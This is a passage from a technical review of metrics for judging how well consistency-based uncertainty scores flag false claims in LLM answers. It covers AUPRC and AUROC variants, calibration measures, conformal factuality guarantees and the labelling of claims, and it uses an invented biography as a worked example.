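If claims are scored at random, precision at every threshold is close to the share of claims in the positive class, so that share is the baseline for AUPRC. For the Tornquist claims, the baseline is 4/7 (0.57) when true claims are the positive class and 3/7 (0.43) when false claims are. With ten times as many false claims, the baseline for true claims falls to 0.12 and AUPRC falls from 0.79 to 0.41, even though the method ranks claims just as well.

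The SelfCheckGPT experiments show how much the choice of positive class can matter. Human annotators found errors in 1,392 of 1,908 sentences that GPT-3 had written, so the guessing level was 72.96 for detecting non-factual sentences and 27.04 for detecting factual ones, on a scale of 0 to 100. Manakul and colleagues report AUPRC for both:

| Score | Detecting non-factual sentences | Detecting factual sentences |
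|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 72.96 | 27.04 |
| Token probability, average over the sentence | 83.21 | 53.97 |
| Token probability, least likely token | 87.51 | 50.46 |
| SelfCheckGPT, NLI variant | 92.50 | 66.08 |
| SelfCheckGPT, prompt variant | 93.42 | 67.09 |

The prompt variant looks nearly perfect in one column and mediocre in the other, though the scores and sentences are the same. Of the two token-probability methods, the one using the least likely token is better at finding false sentences, while the one using the average is better at finding true ones. These differences can arise because AUPRC gives extra weight to the top of the ranking, which holds the most suspicious sentences in the first column and the most trusted ones in the second.

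Manakul and colleagues also tried a harder task, detecting only major errors and excluding completely fabricated passages. The prompt variant's AUPRC was 53.19 on this task, where guessing would score 29.72. The same variant scored 93.42 on the easier task, so a reader's impression of the method depends heavily on which score is quoted.

Comparisons between models run into the same problem. These are results from Bouchard and colleagues for claim-response entailment on biographies, with true claims as the positive class:

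| Model | Share of claims that are true | AUPRC | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

Entailment ranked claims better for Gemini 2.5 Flash than for GPT-4o, even though the AUPRC figures are equal. GPT-4o made fewer errors, so even random scores would have given it an AUPRC of 0.79. Entailment achieved about 64% of the possible improvement over random scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 52% for GPT-4o. An AUPRC is therefore hard to interpret without its base rate.

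### The prediction rejection ratio

Some studies measure how quickly errors disappear as a reader removes the lowest-scoring claims. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) uses this approach for claims in long answers. The measure is the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). To calculate it, a researcher removes claims one at a time from the lowest score upwards and plots the number of errors left after each removal. The area *A* under this curve is small if the errors go early. The ratio compares it with the areas for random and perfect removal:

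PRR = (*A*_random − *A*_score) / (*A*_random − *A*_perfect)

PRR is 0 on average for random removal and 1 for perfect removal. For the Tornquist claims, random removal reduces the three errors to zero in a straight line over seven claims, which gives an area of 10.5. Perfect removal eliminates all three errors in the first three steps, which gives an area of 4.5. Removal by number of supporting responses gives an area of 7, if errors among tied claims disappear at an even rate. PRR is therefore (10.5 − 7)/(10.5 − 4.5) = 3.5/6, or about 0.58.

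When PRR is calculated by plotting the number of errors, it equals exactly 2 × AUROC − 1 for any set of claims with true-or-false labels, so it is AUROC on a different scale. The equality is not exact for versions that plot the accuracy of the remaining claims instead. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, found a nearly perfect rank correlation between PRR and AUROC and focused their analysis on AUROC. PRR is more useful when labels have degrees, such as half marks for a partly wrong sentence.

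### Correlation at the level of whole answers

A reader may also want to know which of several answers is the least accurate. To test this, researchers average the claim scores in each answer, average the labels in the same way, and calculate the correlation between the two averages. The Pearson correlation for average scores *x*ᵢ and accuracies *y*ᵢ is

*r* = Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*) / √(Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)² × Σ(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*)²)

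The Pearson correlation equals 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line, 0 if there is no linear relationship and −1 if they lie on a falling line. The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks instead of values, so it equals 1 whenever scores and accuracies put the answers in the same order. If three answers have average scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 and accuracies of 50%, 60% and 70%, Spearman is 1 and Pearson is 0.92. Ielanskyi and colleagues prefer rank-based measures because they do not require a linear relationship between uncertainty and the risk of error.

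Neither correlation shows which claims in an answer are wrong. Shuffling the scores among an answer's claims would not change their average, so the correlation would stay the same.

A method that ranks individual claims well can still score whole answers poorly. On Llama 4 Maverick's biographies, Bouchard and colleagues found that PageRank had an AUROC of 0.73 for claims, but its average score for each answer had a Pearson correlation of only 0.05 with the answer's accuracy. Betweenness had an AUROC of 0.72 and a correlation of −0.34. An answer's average PageRank partly reflects the size of its graph.

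### Pooled and within-response AUROC

A test set contains claims from many answers, so researchers have to decide which pairs of true and false claims to compare. Pooled AUROC compares every true claim with every false one, while within-response AUROC compares each true claim only with false claims from the same answer.

Ranking claims pooled across answers can give very different results from ranking them within each answer. Suppose nine of ten claims are true in one answer and two of ten in another, and a method scores every claim in the first answer 0.9 and every claim in the second 0.2.

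| Where the two claims come from | Pairs | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the first answer | 9 × 1 = 9 | 4.5 |
| Both from the second answer | 2 × 8 = 16 | 8 |
| True from the first, false from the second | 9 × 8 = 72 | 72 |
| True from the second, false from the first | 2 × 1 = 2 | 0 |
| All | 99 | 84.5 |

If one answer has ten claims, nine of them true, and every claim scores 0.9, while a second has ten claims, two of them true, and every claim scores 0.2, the scores are perfectly calibrated. AUROC pooled across both answers is 84.5/99, or 0.85. Within each answer, however, AUROC is 0.5 because all the claims are tied, so the scores can't help a reader find the two true claims in the second answer.

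Pooled AUROC can also be low when within-response AUROC is perfect. Suppose the true claims in the first answer score 0.5 and the false one 0.4, while in the second answer the true claims score 0.9 and the false ones 0.8. Within-response AUROC is now 1, but the 72 pairs in the third row are all ranked wrongly, so pooled AUROC is 27/99, or 0.27. A researcher who looked only at pooled AUROC would choose the first method, which can't find an error in either answer, over the second, which ranks every false claim below the true claims in the same answer.

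In a test of realistic size, almost every pair of a true and a false claim comes from two different answers. If each of 500 answers has 18 true claims and 7 false ones, pooling gives 31.5 million pairs, of which only 63,000, or 0.2%, come from the same answer. Pooled AUROC can still reflect an ability to find errors within answers, because a method that scores true claims higher within each answer will also tend to score them higher across answers. But a high pooled AUROC can also come entirely from differences between answers. Suppose half of the answers are 90% accurate and half are 50% accurate, with equal numbers of claims. If every claim's score were the accuracy of its whole answer, all claims in an answer would have the same score, yet the pooled AUROC would be 0.74. This is within the range of 0.72 to 0.79 that Bouchard and colleagues report for claim-response entailment on biographies.

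*Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) raises the same objection to pooling results across parts of a benchmark that differ in difficulty. It gives pooled results only for completeness and warns that pooling can reverse the ranking of two methods.

Pooled AUROC suits an organization choosing which of thousands of claims from many answers to send to a fact-checker, while within-response AUROC suits a reader deciding which parts of a single answer to distrust.

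Within-response AUROC is undefined for an answer whose claims are all true or all false. In the earlier example of 25-claim answers, the 28% that contain no error would be excluded. The researcher must then choose how to combine the AUROCs of the remaining answers. Averaging over answers gives an answer with one false claim as much influence as an answer with ten, although the first answer's AUROC depends entirely on where that one claim ranks. Averaging over pairs of one true and one false claim gives more influence to answers with many claims of both kinds.

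### Which one studies report

Studies of consistency scoring usually report one AUROC for each model and set of prompts. They calculate it over the claims from all the answers together, often without calling it pooled. Bouchard and colleagues report their results this way. *IUQ* (2026), which samples five answers per prompt, also reports AUROC for each model and dataset, along with AUPRC and Pearson correlation.

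The existing names for these measures are confusing. In their benchmark, SALT, Amit and colleagues call pooled AUROC "macro-AUROC" and within-response AUROC "micro-AUROC". This reverses the usage in most work on classification, where "macro" means calculating a measure for each group and averaging the results, and "micro" means pooling everything. They say they took the terms from *CLUE* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024), one of the few studies of agreement between sampled answers to report both measures. *CLUE* doesn't define the terms, but it describes each question as a separate classification task, which fits the common usage better.

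In their tests on three question-answering datasets, with five answers per question from GPT-3.5, macro AUROC was between 0.87 and 0.88 and micro AUROC between 0.80 and 0.84. On the common reading of these terms, the method ranked claims better within questions than across them, but on SALT's reading it ranked them better across questions.

These figures are weak evidence about factual errors. The method scores "concepts", such as "Evolution of basketball", many of which can't be true or false. The labels come from an NLI classifier rather than fact-checking. The same classifier is used to measure whether a concept agrees with the sampled answers and to label whether it matches the dataset's reference answer, so any bias in the classifier can affect both the score and the label. The researchers also dropped concepts for which the classifier's result was unclear, which makes the remaining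 ones easier to separate.

Better evidence from other kinds of confidence score suggests that ranking true claims above false ones within an answer is hard. SALT consists of tasks with a single correct output, such as multiplying matrices or writing out the complement of a DNA sequence, so a program can label every item without a judge. Amit and colleagues used it to test token probabilities and stated confidence in more than 50 models. For individual items such as matrix entries, many models had a within-response AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7.

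Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, found a similar pattern for whole responses to mathematics and science questions. They tested four token-based scores on five models. In every combination, the score was better at identifying questions the model tended to get right than at separating right from wrong responses to the same question. For GPT-OSS-20B, all four scores were close to chance at separating right from wrong responses to the same question.

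Neither study used sampling-based consistency, which might do better. Results for PageRank and betweenness hint that it can separate true claims from false ones within an answer. Their averages for each of Llama 4 Maverick's biographies did not rise with accuracy in any useful way, so their AUROC of over 0.7 for claims probably comes in good part from differences within biographies. Anyone with the claim-level data from an existing study could test this directly, without new answers or labels, by recalculating AUROC using only pairs of claims from the same answer.

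## Calibration, thresholds and the removal of doubtful claims

The consistency score estimates how often the model makes a claim, which can be higher or lower than the claim's chance of being true. A claim supported by four of five sampled responses therefore does not necessarily have an 80% chance of being true. In the Tornquist example, the claims about Bergen, the mosses and Oslo all score 0.8, but the Oslo claim is false, while the cello claim is true despite scoring only 0.2.

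Sampling settings also change the score. If a claim depends on the model drawing its most probable token, raising the temperature lowers the claim's score, even though temperature does not affect whether the claim is true.

Scores are calibrated if 80% of the claims scored 0.8 are true, 30% of those scored 0.3 are true, and so on. A score can rank claims well and still be badly calibrated. In the biographies that Bouchard and colleagues collected from Gemini 2.5 Flash, PageRank had an AUROC of 0.77. But PageRank values add up to 1 over a graph, and these graphs had roughly 77 nodes, so the average value was about 0.013. If these values were read as probabilities, they would imply that almost every claim was false, when most were true.

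### The Brier score and expected calibration error

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a claim's score *s* and its label *y*, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one:

Brier = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (*s*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

Lower is better. For the Tornquist claims, with the share of supporting responses as the score:

| Claim | Score | Label | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botanist | 1.0 | 1 | 0.00 |
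| Bergen | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Mosses | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Cello | 0.2 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Oslo | 0.8 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Book in 1952 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Medal | 0.0 | 0 | 0.00 |

The differences add up to 1.40, so the Brier score is 1.40/7 = 0.20. The cello and Oslo claims account for 1.28 of that total. Scoring every claim at the base rate of 4/7 would give a Brier score of 0.245, so the agreement scores are only a little better than a constant.

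Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration alone. A researcher sorts the claims into bins by score, finds the gap between the average score and the share of true claims in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of claims *n*_b:

ECE = Σ_b (*n*_b/*N*) × |share true in bin *b* − average score in bin *b*|

The result depends on the bins. For the same seven claims:

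| Bins | ECE |
|---|---|
| All claims together | 0.03 |
| Two bins, divided at 0.5 | 0.14 |
| One bin for each distinct score | 0.14 |
| One bin for each claim | 0.31 |

With a single bin, low scores that are too low cancel out high scores that are too high, so calibration looks excellent. Very narrow bins make calibration look worse than it is. In a bin with one claim, the share of true claims is either 0 or 1, so any score in between counts as an error. In bins of ten claims, a perfectly calibrated score of 0.8 would differ from the share of true claims by about 0.10 on average, by chance. With 1,000 claims per bin, the average difference would be about 0.01.

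A score can also have a perfect ECE of 0 without containing any information about individual claims. If 4/7 of the claims are true and every claim scores 4/7, all the claims fall into one bin, where the average score equals the share of true claims. ECE is then 0, although the AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

The Brier score avoids this because it combines calibration with the ability to separate claims. When claims with the same score form a group, it splits exactly into three parts:

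Brier = miscalibration − separation + *p*(1 − *p*)

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between a group's score and its share of true claims. Separation is the average squared gap between that share and the base rate *p*. For Tornquist, the Brier score is 0.033 − 0.078 + 0.245 = 0.200. The constant score has neither miscalibration nor separation. The last term depends only on the base rate, so Brier scores from test sets with different base rates are not directly comparable.

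### How well calibrated the scores are

Bouchard and colleagues report an ECE of 0.10 to 0.15 for claim-response entailment on biographies, depending on the model, and 0.14 to 0.17 on their science and geography prompts. ECE was 0.63 to 0.78 for PageRank and betweenness, and 0.59 to 0.75 for Laplacian centrality. These three measures give nearly every claim a score close to zero, so their ECE is close to the base rate. Closeness was much better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.09 to 0.21.

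The Brier scores are less encouraging than the ECE of 0.10 to 0.15. The table compares claim-response entailment with a constant prediction of *p*, the share of correct claims, which has a Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*).

| Model | Biographies: constant | Biographies: entailment | Science and geography: constant | Science and geography: entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
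| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

Raw entailment scores, when read as probabilities, predict whether a claim is correct better than a constant equal to the model's overall accuracy for four of the five models on biographies, but for none on the science and geography prompts. The scores still rank the science and geography claims better than chance.

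*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of claim-level calibration. They tested seven open-weight models on biographies, questions covering 38 topics, and subjects that people had raised with chatbots. They sampled 20 responses to each prompt, and an LLM judged whether each response supported a given claim. The share of responses supporting the claim had an ECE of 10% to 14% on biographies, 6% to 9% on the 38 topics and 9% to 13% on the chatbot subjects. They give about 1% as typical of a well-calibrated model.

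They also tried leaving out responses that didn't mention the claim, so that the score became the number of supporting responses divided by the number that either supported or contradicted it. On biographies this raised ECE to between 37% and 42% for the three models they tested this way, and AUROC fell from over 0.8 to about 0.65. The Tornquist claims suggest that this method leaves too little evidence to judge a claim, even though a response's failure to mention a claim is poor evidence against it. One response mentions the cello and none contradicts it, so the cello would score 1/1, as would a false detail that recurred once by chance. The medal, which no response mentions, would score 0/0.

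Calibration looked better for whole answers than for individual claims. When Zhang, Yang and colleagues averaged the claim scores in each biography and compared the result with the biography's accuracy, ECE fell from 10–14% to 5–9% for the same three models. Some of this improvement is probably due to scores that are too high for some claims offsetting scores that are too low for others, as can happen within a single bin. An answer's average score can therefore be well calibrated even when the scores for its individual claims are not.

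Agreement was not better calibrated in larger models. Its ECE on biographies was 10.0% for Llama 3 with both 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, while the ECE of stated confidence fell from 26.8% to 10.6%. On the 38 topics, the smaller Llama's stated confidence was better calibrated than agreement (an ECE of 3.5% against 8.5%) but ranked claims worse (an AUROC of 0.67 against 0.77). Combining the two signals, with weights that depended on how far they disagreed, reduced the smaller Llama's ECE on biographies from 10.0% to 4.1%. The gains were much smaller for the other two models.

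### Correcting the scores with labelled claims

All these figures are for raw scores. A researcher with labelled claims can learn what each score is worth and convert it into a better probability. Histogram binning replaces every score in a bin with the share of true claims that the researcher observed there. If 67% of the claims scored 0.8 in a large labelled set were true, a new claim with that score would get 0.67. Platt scaling fits a curve with two parameters, *a* and *b*:

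probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* + *bs*)))

If *b* is positive, Platt scaling keeps the claims in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change. Binning gives all the claims in a bin the same value, which creates ties. Amit and colleagues tested token probabilities on tasks with a single correct output and found that binning gave the lowest ECE of the methods they compared, but made the ranking worse.

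The correction can be large. In *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, Liu and Wu (2024) had two 7-billion-parameter models write biographies of 8,541 people, whose names came from short answers to Google search questions or from the accompanying Wikipedia articles. They scored each claim by the share of further biographies that contained it, then fitted the corrections on 80% of the people and tested them on the rest. For Llama 2, the raw scores had a Brier score of 0.475, far worse than the 0.25 from scoring every claim 0.5. Platt scaling reduced it to 0.152 and binning to 0.169.

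Their raw scores were also much worse calibrated than those of Zhang, Yang and colleagues, although both studies used the share of supporting responses. The average squared gap was 0.32, or a typical gap of 0.57. The studies used different models and people, and different software to judge whether a response contained a claim. A calibration result therefore applies to a particular combination of model, prompts and support judge, and may not hold for agreement scores in general.

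Recalibrating on everyone's biographies together can leave large errors for some groups of people. Liu and Wu used Wikidata, a public database, to form 77 overlapping groups from attributes such as sex, taken singly and in pairs. After Platt scaling, the squared calibration error for Llama 2 was 0.00022 overall but 0.058 in the worst group. Taking square roots, the scores were typically off by about 1.5 percentage points overall and 24 points in the worst group. The worst group's error was therefore about 16 times as large, enough to make the probabilities misleading for that group.

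The remedy is multicalibration, which aims for calibration within every listed group as well as overall. One version adds a term for each group to the Platt formula, so two claims with the same agreement score can get different probabilities if their subjects belong to different groups. This reduced the worst group's typical gap to about 8 points. Another version repeatedly finds the combination of group and score range with the largest error, weighted by size, and shifts the scores there. It reduced the gap to about 12 points. Chance alone can't explain why these corrections worked so well on people not used to fit them, although the worst of 77 groups will always look bad partly by chance. Both versions need labelled claims and can only correct for listed groups.

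### Choosing a threshold and using it elsewhere

Calibrated probabilities make it easy to decide which claims to accept. If accepting a false claim does *c* times as much harm as rejecting a true one, a reader should accept claims whose probability of being true exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*). If *c* is 9, the threshold is 0.9. Raw agreement scores can't be used this way, so users have to find a threshold by testing different values on labelled claims, which they may not have for their subject.

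Bouchard and colleagues tested whether a threshold tuned on one set of prompts works on another. Using Llama 4 Maverick's answers, they chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)) on half the claims. They then applied the threshold to held-out claims from the same set of prompts and from the other set. The table gives their results for claim-response entailment, plus a last row calculated from the shares of correct claims (0.686 and 0.734).

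| Threshold | F1 on biographies | F1 on science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned on the same prompts | 0.840 | 0.844 |
| Tuned on the other prompts | 0.812 | 0.829 |
| None (accept every claim) | 0.814 | 0.847 |

The researchers conclude that thresholds transfer well, because the losses are under 0.03. However, accepting every claim does as well as the transferred threshold on biographies and slightly better than either threshold on the other prompts. When most claims are true, F1 tends to be highest at thresholds so low that they reject very little, and such thresholds are easy to transfer. The experiment provides little evidence about how well a stricter threshold would transfer, such as one chosen to make 95% of the accepted claims true.

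A threshold tuned for one score is unsafe to use with another. On biographies, applying the best threshold for closeness to entailment scores gave an F1 of only 0.757. For sentences, a threshold tuned on the cosine similarity of answers to questions reduced the F1 of entailment from 0.625 to 0.403. The scores spread over different ranges, so the same threshold can be stricter for one than for another.

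### Removing doubtful claims

A more practical test of a score is whether deleting low-scoring claims makes an answer more accurate. Jiang and colleagues proposed a procedure for this called uncertainty-aware decoding, which removes claims that score below a threshold and has an LLM write a new answer from the rest. When Bouchard and colleagues removed the lower-scoring half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, accuracy rose from 0.72 to about 0.90.

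The cost of this improvement follows from the same figures. Out of every 100 claims:

| | True | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 72 | 28 | 100 |
| Kept | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Removed | 27 | 23 | 50 |

The procedure removes about 82% of the false claims and about 38% of the true ones, and more than half of the claims it deletes are true. With a perfect score, it would have removed all 28 false claims and only 22 true ones. The five remaining false claims have relatively high agreement, and they now appear in a shorter text with fewer obvious signs of doubt. Bouchard and colleagues warn that readers may trust such a text too much, so their software also reports the original answer and the score of every claim.

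Counting claims also treats all of them as equally valuable, although details such as the cello are more likely to go than general statements such as "Tornquist was a botanist". Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, measure what remains by how far each claim narrows down the possibilities:

information = 1 − log(number of people who fit the claim) / log(number of people)

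Wikidata lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore carries 0.39 units of information and "born in England" 0.28. Coverage is the share of the original answer's information that remains in the revised answer.

This suggests making doubtful claims vaguer instead of deleting them. For example, a doubtful claim that Tornquist published her first book in 1952 could become a claim that the book appeared in the mid-twentieth century. Goren and colleagues had five models write several progressively vaguer versions of each doubtful claim and kept the most specific one that passed the confidence threshold. They plotted the share of false claims against coverage at every threshold and compared the areas under the curves, where a smaller area is better. Making claims vaguer gave a smaller area than deleting them, by 21% on biographies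 and 13% on questions about other subjects. These experiments used the models' stated confidence as the score. With agreement scores, each vaguer version would also have to be compared with the sampled responses.

### A guarantee for the whole answer

Claim removal raises accuracy by an amount that the user discovers only afterwards. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, reverse the order. The user first chooses an acceptable error rate α, and a procedure called conformal prediction then sets the threshold so that, with probability at least 1 − α, every claim left in the answer is true. It works as follows:

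1. Collect *n* prompts, generate an answer to each, and score and label all the claims.
2. For each answer, find the safe threshold, the lowest one at which no false claim remains there or at any higher threshold. For the Tornquist biography this is five supporting responses, because the false Oslo claim has four. Only "Tornquist was a botanist" would survive.
3. Sort the *n* safe thresholds from lowest to highest and take the one in position *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
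4. In the answer to any new prompt, delete every claim that scores below this threshold.

The proof uses the new answer's own safe threshold, which is unknown. If the new prompt is exchangeable with the *n* labelled ones, meaning that every order of the *n* + 1 prompts is equally likely, its safe threshold is equally likely to fall in any of the *n* + 1 positions. The chance that it lies at or below position *k* is therefore *k*/(*n* + 1), which is at least 1 − α. With 50 labelled prompts and α = 0.2, *k* is 41 and the chance is 41/51, or 80.4%. The same 50 prompts can't support a 99% guarantee, because *k* would be 51, and such a guarantee needs at least 99 prompts.

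The proof does not require the scores to be calibrated or even informative. The guarantee would hold with random scores, but nearly every claim would be removed. Better scores allow more of the answer to be kept. Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 prompts from each of three datasets and labelled the claims in its answers by hand. They scored each claim by how many of five sampled responses contained it and used GPT-4's stated confidence to break ties. The share of biographies with no false claims rose from about 25% to about 80%, and roughly half of the claims remained. For questions typed into Google, removing a quarter of the claims raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 percentage points. In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, the method removed his date of birth and three award nominations but kept the main outline of his career.

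Exchangeability is a demanding assumption outside an experiment. It holds if the labelled prompts and the new ones are random draws from the same population. It fails if someone sets the threshold using prompts about famous people and then asks about obscure ones, and it can also fail if the model changes. Even when it holds, the guarantee is an average over prompts. If half of the prompts concern famous people and half obscure ones, answers could be fully correct 95% of the time for the first group and 65% for the second, and the 80% guarantee would still be met. The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of labelled prompts. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 prompts in half, setting the threshold on one half and testing it on the other, the share of fully correct answers had a standard deviation of about 0.09.

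Later researchers have tried to make the guarantee hold for particular kinds of prompt. Liu and Wu found that standard conformal methods met their targets almost exactly over all biographies combined but missed them by up to 0.1 on average across their 77 groups. Adjusting the thresholds by group reduced these errors, though by less than multicalibration had reduced calibration errors. Liu and Wu also describe a method by Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) that instead guarantees that at least a chosen proportion of the claims is kept.

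Other versions relax the requirement that every remaining claim be true, which becomes harder to meet as answers get longer. Mohri and Hashimoto show that the same proof works for a weaker guarantee, such as at least 90% of the remaining claims being true, but found that this saved few additional claims. Goren and colleagues set a target for the overall share of false claims. They choose the threshold from labelled claims in a similar way, but replace doubtful claims with vaguer ones instead of deleting them. In 500 trials on each of two datasets, with 30% of the prompts used to set the threshold, the share of false claims was close to the target on average but varied from trial to trial.

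## Deciding whether a claim is true

AUROC, calibration error and conformal thresholds all depend on claims that someone has labelled true or false. Researchers label claims in several steps, and their choices at each step affect which claims are tested and what "true" and "false" mean in the results. One sentence from the invented Tornquist biography shows most of the difficulties: "She studied at the University of Oslo, published her first book in 1952 and received a royal medal in 1970."

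Most tests follow one of three protocols. FActScore (Min and colleagues) checks biographies against Wikipedia. SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, 2024) checks claims with Google Search. VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) also uses Google Search but extracts only claims that a source could plausibly confirm or refute. Newer studies tend to keep the protocol and change the model. Bouchard and colleagues ran FActScore's procedure with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore with GPT-5. Accuracy figures from 2023 and 2024 are therefore for graders that researchers have largely replaced.

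### Splitting the sentence into claims

The Tornquist sentence divides easily into three claims, about Oslo, the book and the medal, but it is less clear how finely to divide a sentence. Bouchard and colleagues gave their extractor a worked example about the astronaut Michael Collins. One of its eight claims is that Collins was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission in 1969. That claim already contains two of the others, that he was the Command Module Pilot and that he was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission.

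An extractor that copied this pattern would turn the invented medal into three false claims: Tornquist received a medal, a royal medal, and a royal medal in 1970. No sampled response supports any of them, so all three would rank below the four true claims. Near-duplicates give extra weight to whatever the extractor repeats, so the biography's AUROC would rise from 9.5/12 (0.79) to 17.5/20 (0.88) even though the biography and the sampled responses had not changed.

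Song and colleagues found the same fault in SAFE, which extracted four overlapping claims from a description of Longwood House, beginning with "Longwood House is a place." People seem to prefer coarser units. When Min and colleagues had annotators revise facts extracted by an LLM, the annotators merged facts in 34% of cases and split them in 18%.

Some claims can't be split without losing their meaning. In an example from Song and colleagues, Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as a martial artist. A grader can confirm the victory and the reputation separately without learning whether the victory strengthened the reputation. Such claims are more common outside biographies. Claims in FActScore's biographies averaged 7 words, compared with 12 in GPT-4's answers to questions from a forum where people ask for simple explanations.

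An extractor can also misstate the answer or miss part of it. Two researchers on Bouchard's team compared 410 extracted claims with the 15 responses they came from. They judged 409 faithful and found only three claims that the extractor had missed. This is reassuring about the extractor, though the sample is small and a faithfully extracted claim can still be false.

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) compared several extractors on whether the source text entails their claims, how much of the checkable content they cover, and whether they leave out context that would change the verdict. Its extractor, Claimify, did best or tied for best on all three, and the source text entailed 99% of its claims. Claimify also identifies sentences that have more than one plausible reading when the context doesn't settle which is right. An extractor without this step has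 to pick one reading, and its output doesn't show the grader that there was another.

### Restoring missing context

"She studied at the University of Oslo" doesn't work as a search query because it doesn't identify the person. Song and colleagues give a real example, "His notable film credits include The Game", which FActScore's extractor took from a biography of Lanny Flaherty. The pronoun does little harm in FActScore, because the grader checks every claim against one article chosen in advance. A protocol that searches the web has to replace the pronoun with a name. SAFE does this with a separate LLM request for each claim. VeriScore's extractor is instead given the original question and the surrounding text, up to three sentences before the current one and one after it. Bouchard and colleagues told their extractor to avoid pronouns, but 13 of the 410 claims still couldn't be understood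 alone.

Missing context is most visible in pronouns, but claims can lose other details too. If an extractor shortens "published her first book in 1952" to "published a book in 1952", a false claim may become a true one. Another example from Song and colleagues is a claim about a systematic review of sex differences in the effects of nicotine, published in a named journal in 2019. Their annotators could neither confirm nor reject the claim because it doesn't identify the review.

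A claim may also depend on another claim. One biography in Min and colleagues' data said that Ylona Garcia had appeared in a television program, but Wikipedia did not support this. The extractor had also produced the claim that the program was a TV show, which is true but doesn't belong in the biography if Garcia wasn't in the program. The annotators labelled this second claim "irrelevant", a third category alongside "supported" and "not supported".

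### Setting aside opinions and uncheckable statements

No reference source could settle whether Tornquist wrote beautifully about mosses, but if the biography had said so, FActScore's extractor would still have produced a claim from it. SAFE also extracts everything, including statements such as "I am 1000% better", and then uses an LLM to filter for claims relevant enough to check. Song and colleagues applied this filter to 211 claims from five texts. It removed 11% of them, but more than half of the removed claims were relevant.

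VeriScore tries to avoid the problem by extracting only claims about an event or a state that reliable sources could verify. Human raters preferred its claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 comparisons, but the setup favored VeriScore in two ways. The researchers told raters to choose the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore's extractor is designed to produce, and they left out SAFE's relevance filter to save time and money.

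Bouchard and colleagues extract every claim, then have an LLM classify each as objective or subjective and keep only the objective ones. The boundary is not sharp, since their extraction examples include the claim that Emory University "has a strong athletics program", which seems subjective by their own definition.

The filter can also remove a large part of the data. Llama 4 Maverick wrote 500 biographies averaging 21.65 claims each, or about 10,800 in all. Only 7,972 objective claims entered the threshold experiment, so about a quarter apparently dropped out. The same calculation gives about 3% for the science and geography prompts. The biography results therefore cover a more selective set of claims than the science and geography results do.

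Sentences were not filtered this way, because one sentence can mix facts and opinions. In Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, the grader accepted 72% of claims and 46% of sentences. The difference in filtering may explain part of this gap, and it makes AUROC harder to compare between claims and sentences.

### Finding the evidence

Before checking the Oslo claim, the grader has to find the right Edda Tornquist. If a chemist of the same name had studied in Oslo, a web search might return the chemist's page, and the grader would mark a false claim true. Checking claims against one article per subject avoids this if the researcher has picked the right article, but people still confuse subjects with similar names. Some disagreements between Min and colleagues' annotators arose because one had read about Carlos Alfonso and the other about Carlos J. Alfonso.

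The amount of text the grader sees also affects its accuracy. FActScore's automatic version retrieves five passages of up to 256 tokens each from the article about the subject. Min and colleagues examined 30 errors made by a ChatGPT-based grader and traced 70% of them to passages that contained no direct evidence for or against the claim. To establish that an actor did not appear in a film, for instance, a grader may need to read the whole page. Bouchard and colleagues compare each claim with the text of the article rather than with retrieved passages.

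Web search covers more sources but usually supplies only short extracts. VeriScore gives its grader the titles and snippets of up to ten results. Song and colleagues read the full pages for 15 claims that the titles and snippets had left unresolved, and could confirm only one more, that Google's Angular software supports a technique called dependency injection. Further searching produced weak evidence against one other claim and nothing on most of the rest.

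Sources also change. Jack Leach, an English cricketer in Min and colleagues' data, was listed in the England team's current squad, but the claim that he is a member could be true according to one copy of Wikipedia and false according to a later one. Min and colleagues had their automatic grader check claims against Wikipedia as it stood on April 1, 2023. *HalluLens* (2025) distinguishes testing whether an answer is correct today, which suits search engines, from testing whether a model has departed from its training data, which suits a static source. An outdated claim that matches the training data counts as an error only in the first test.

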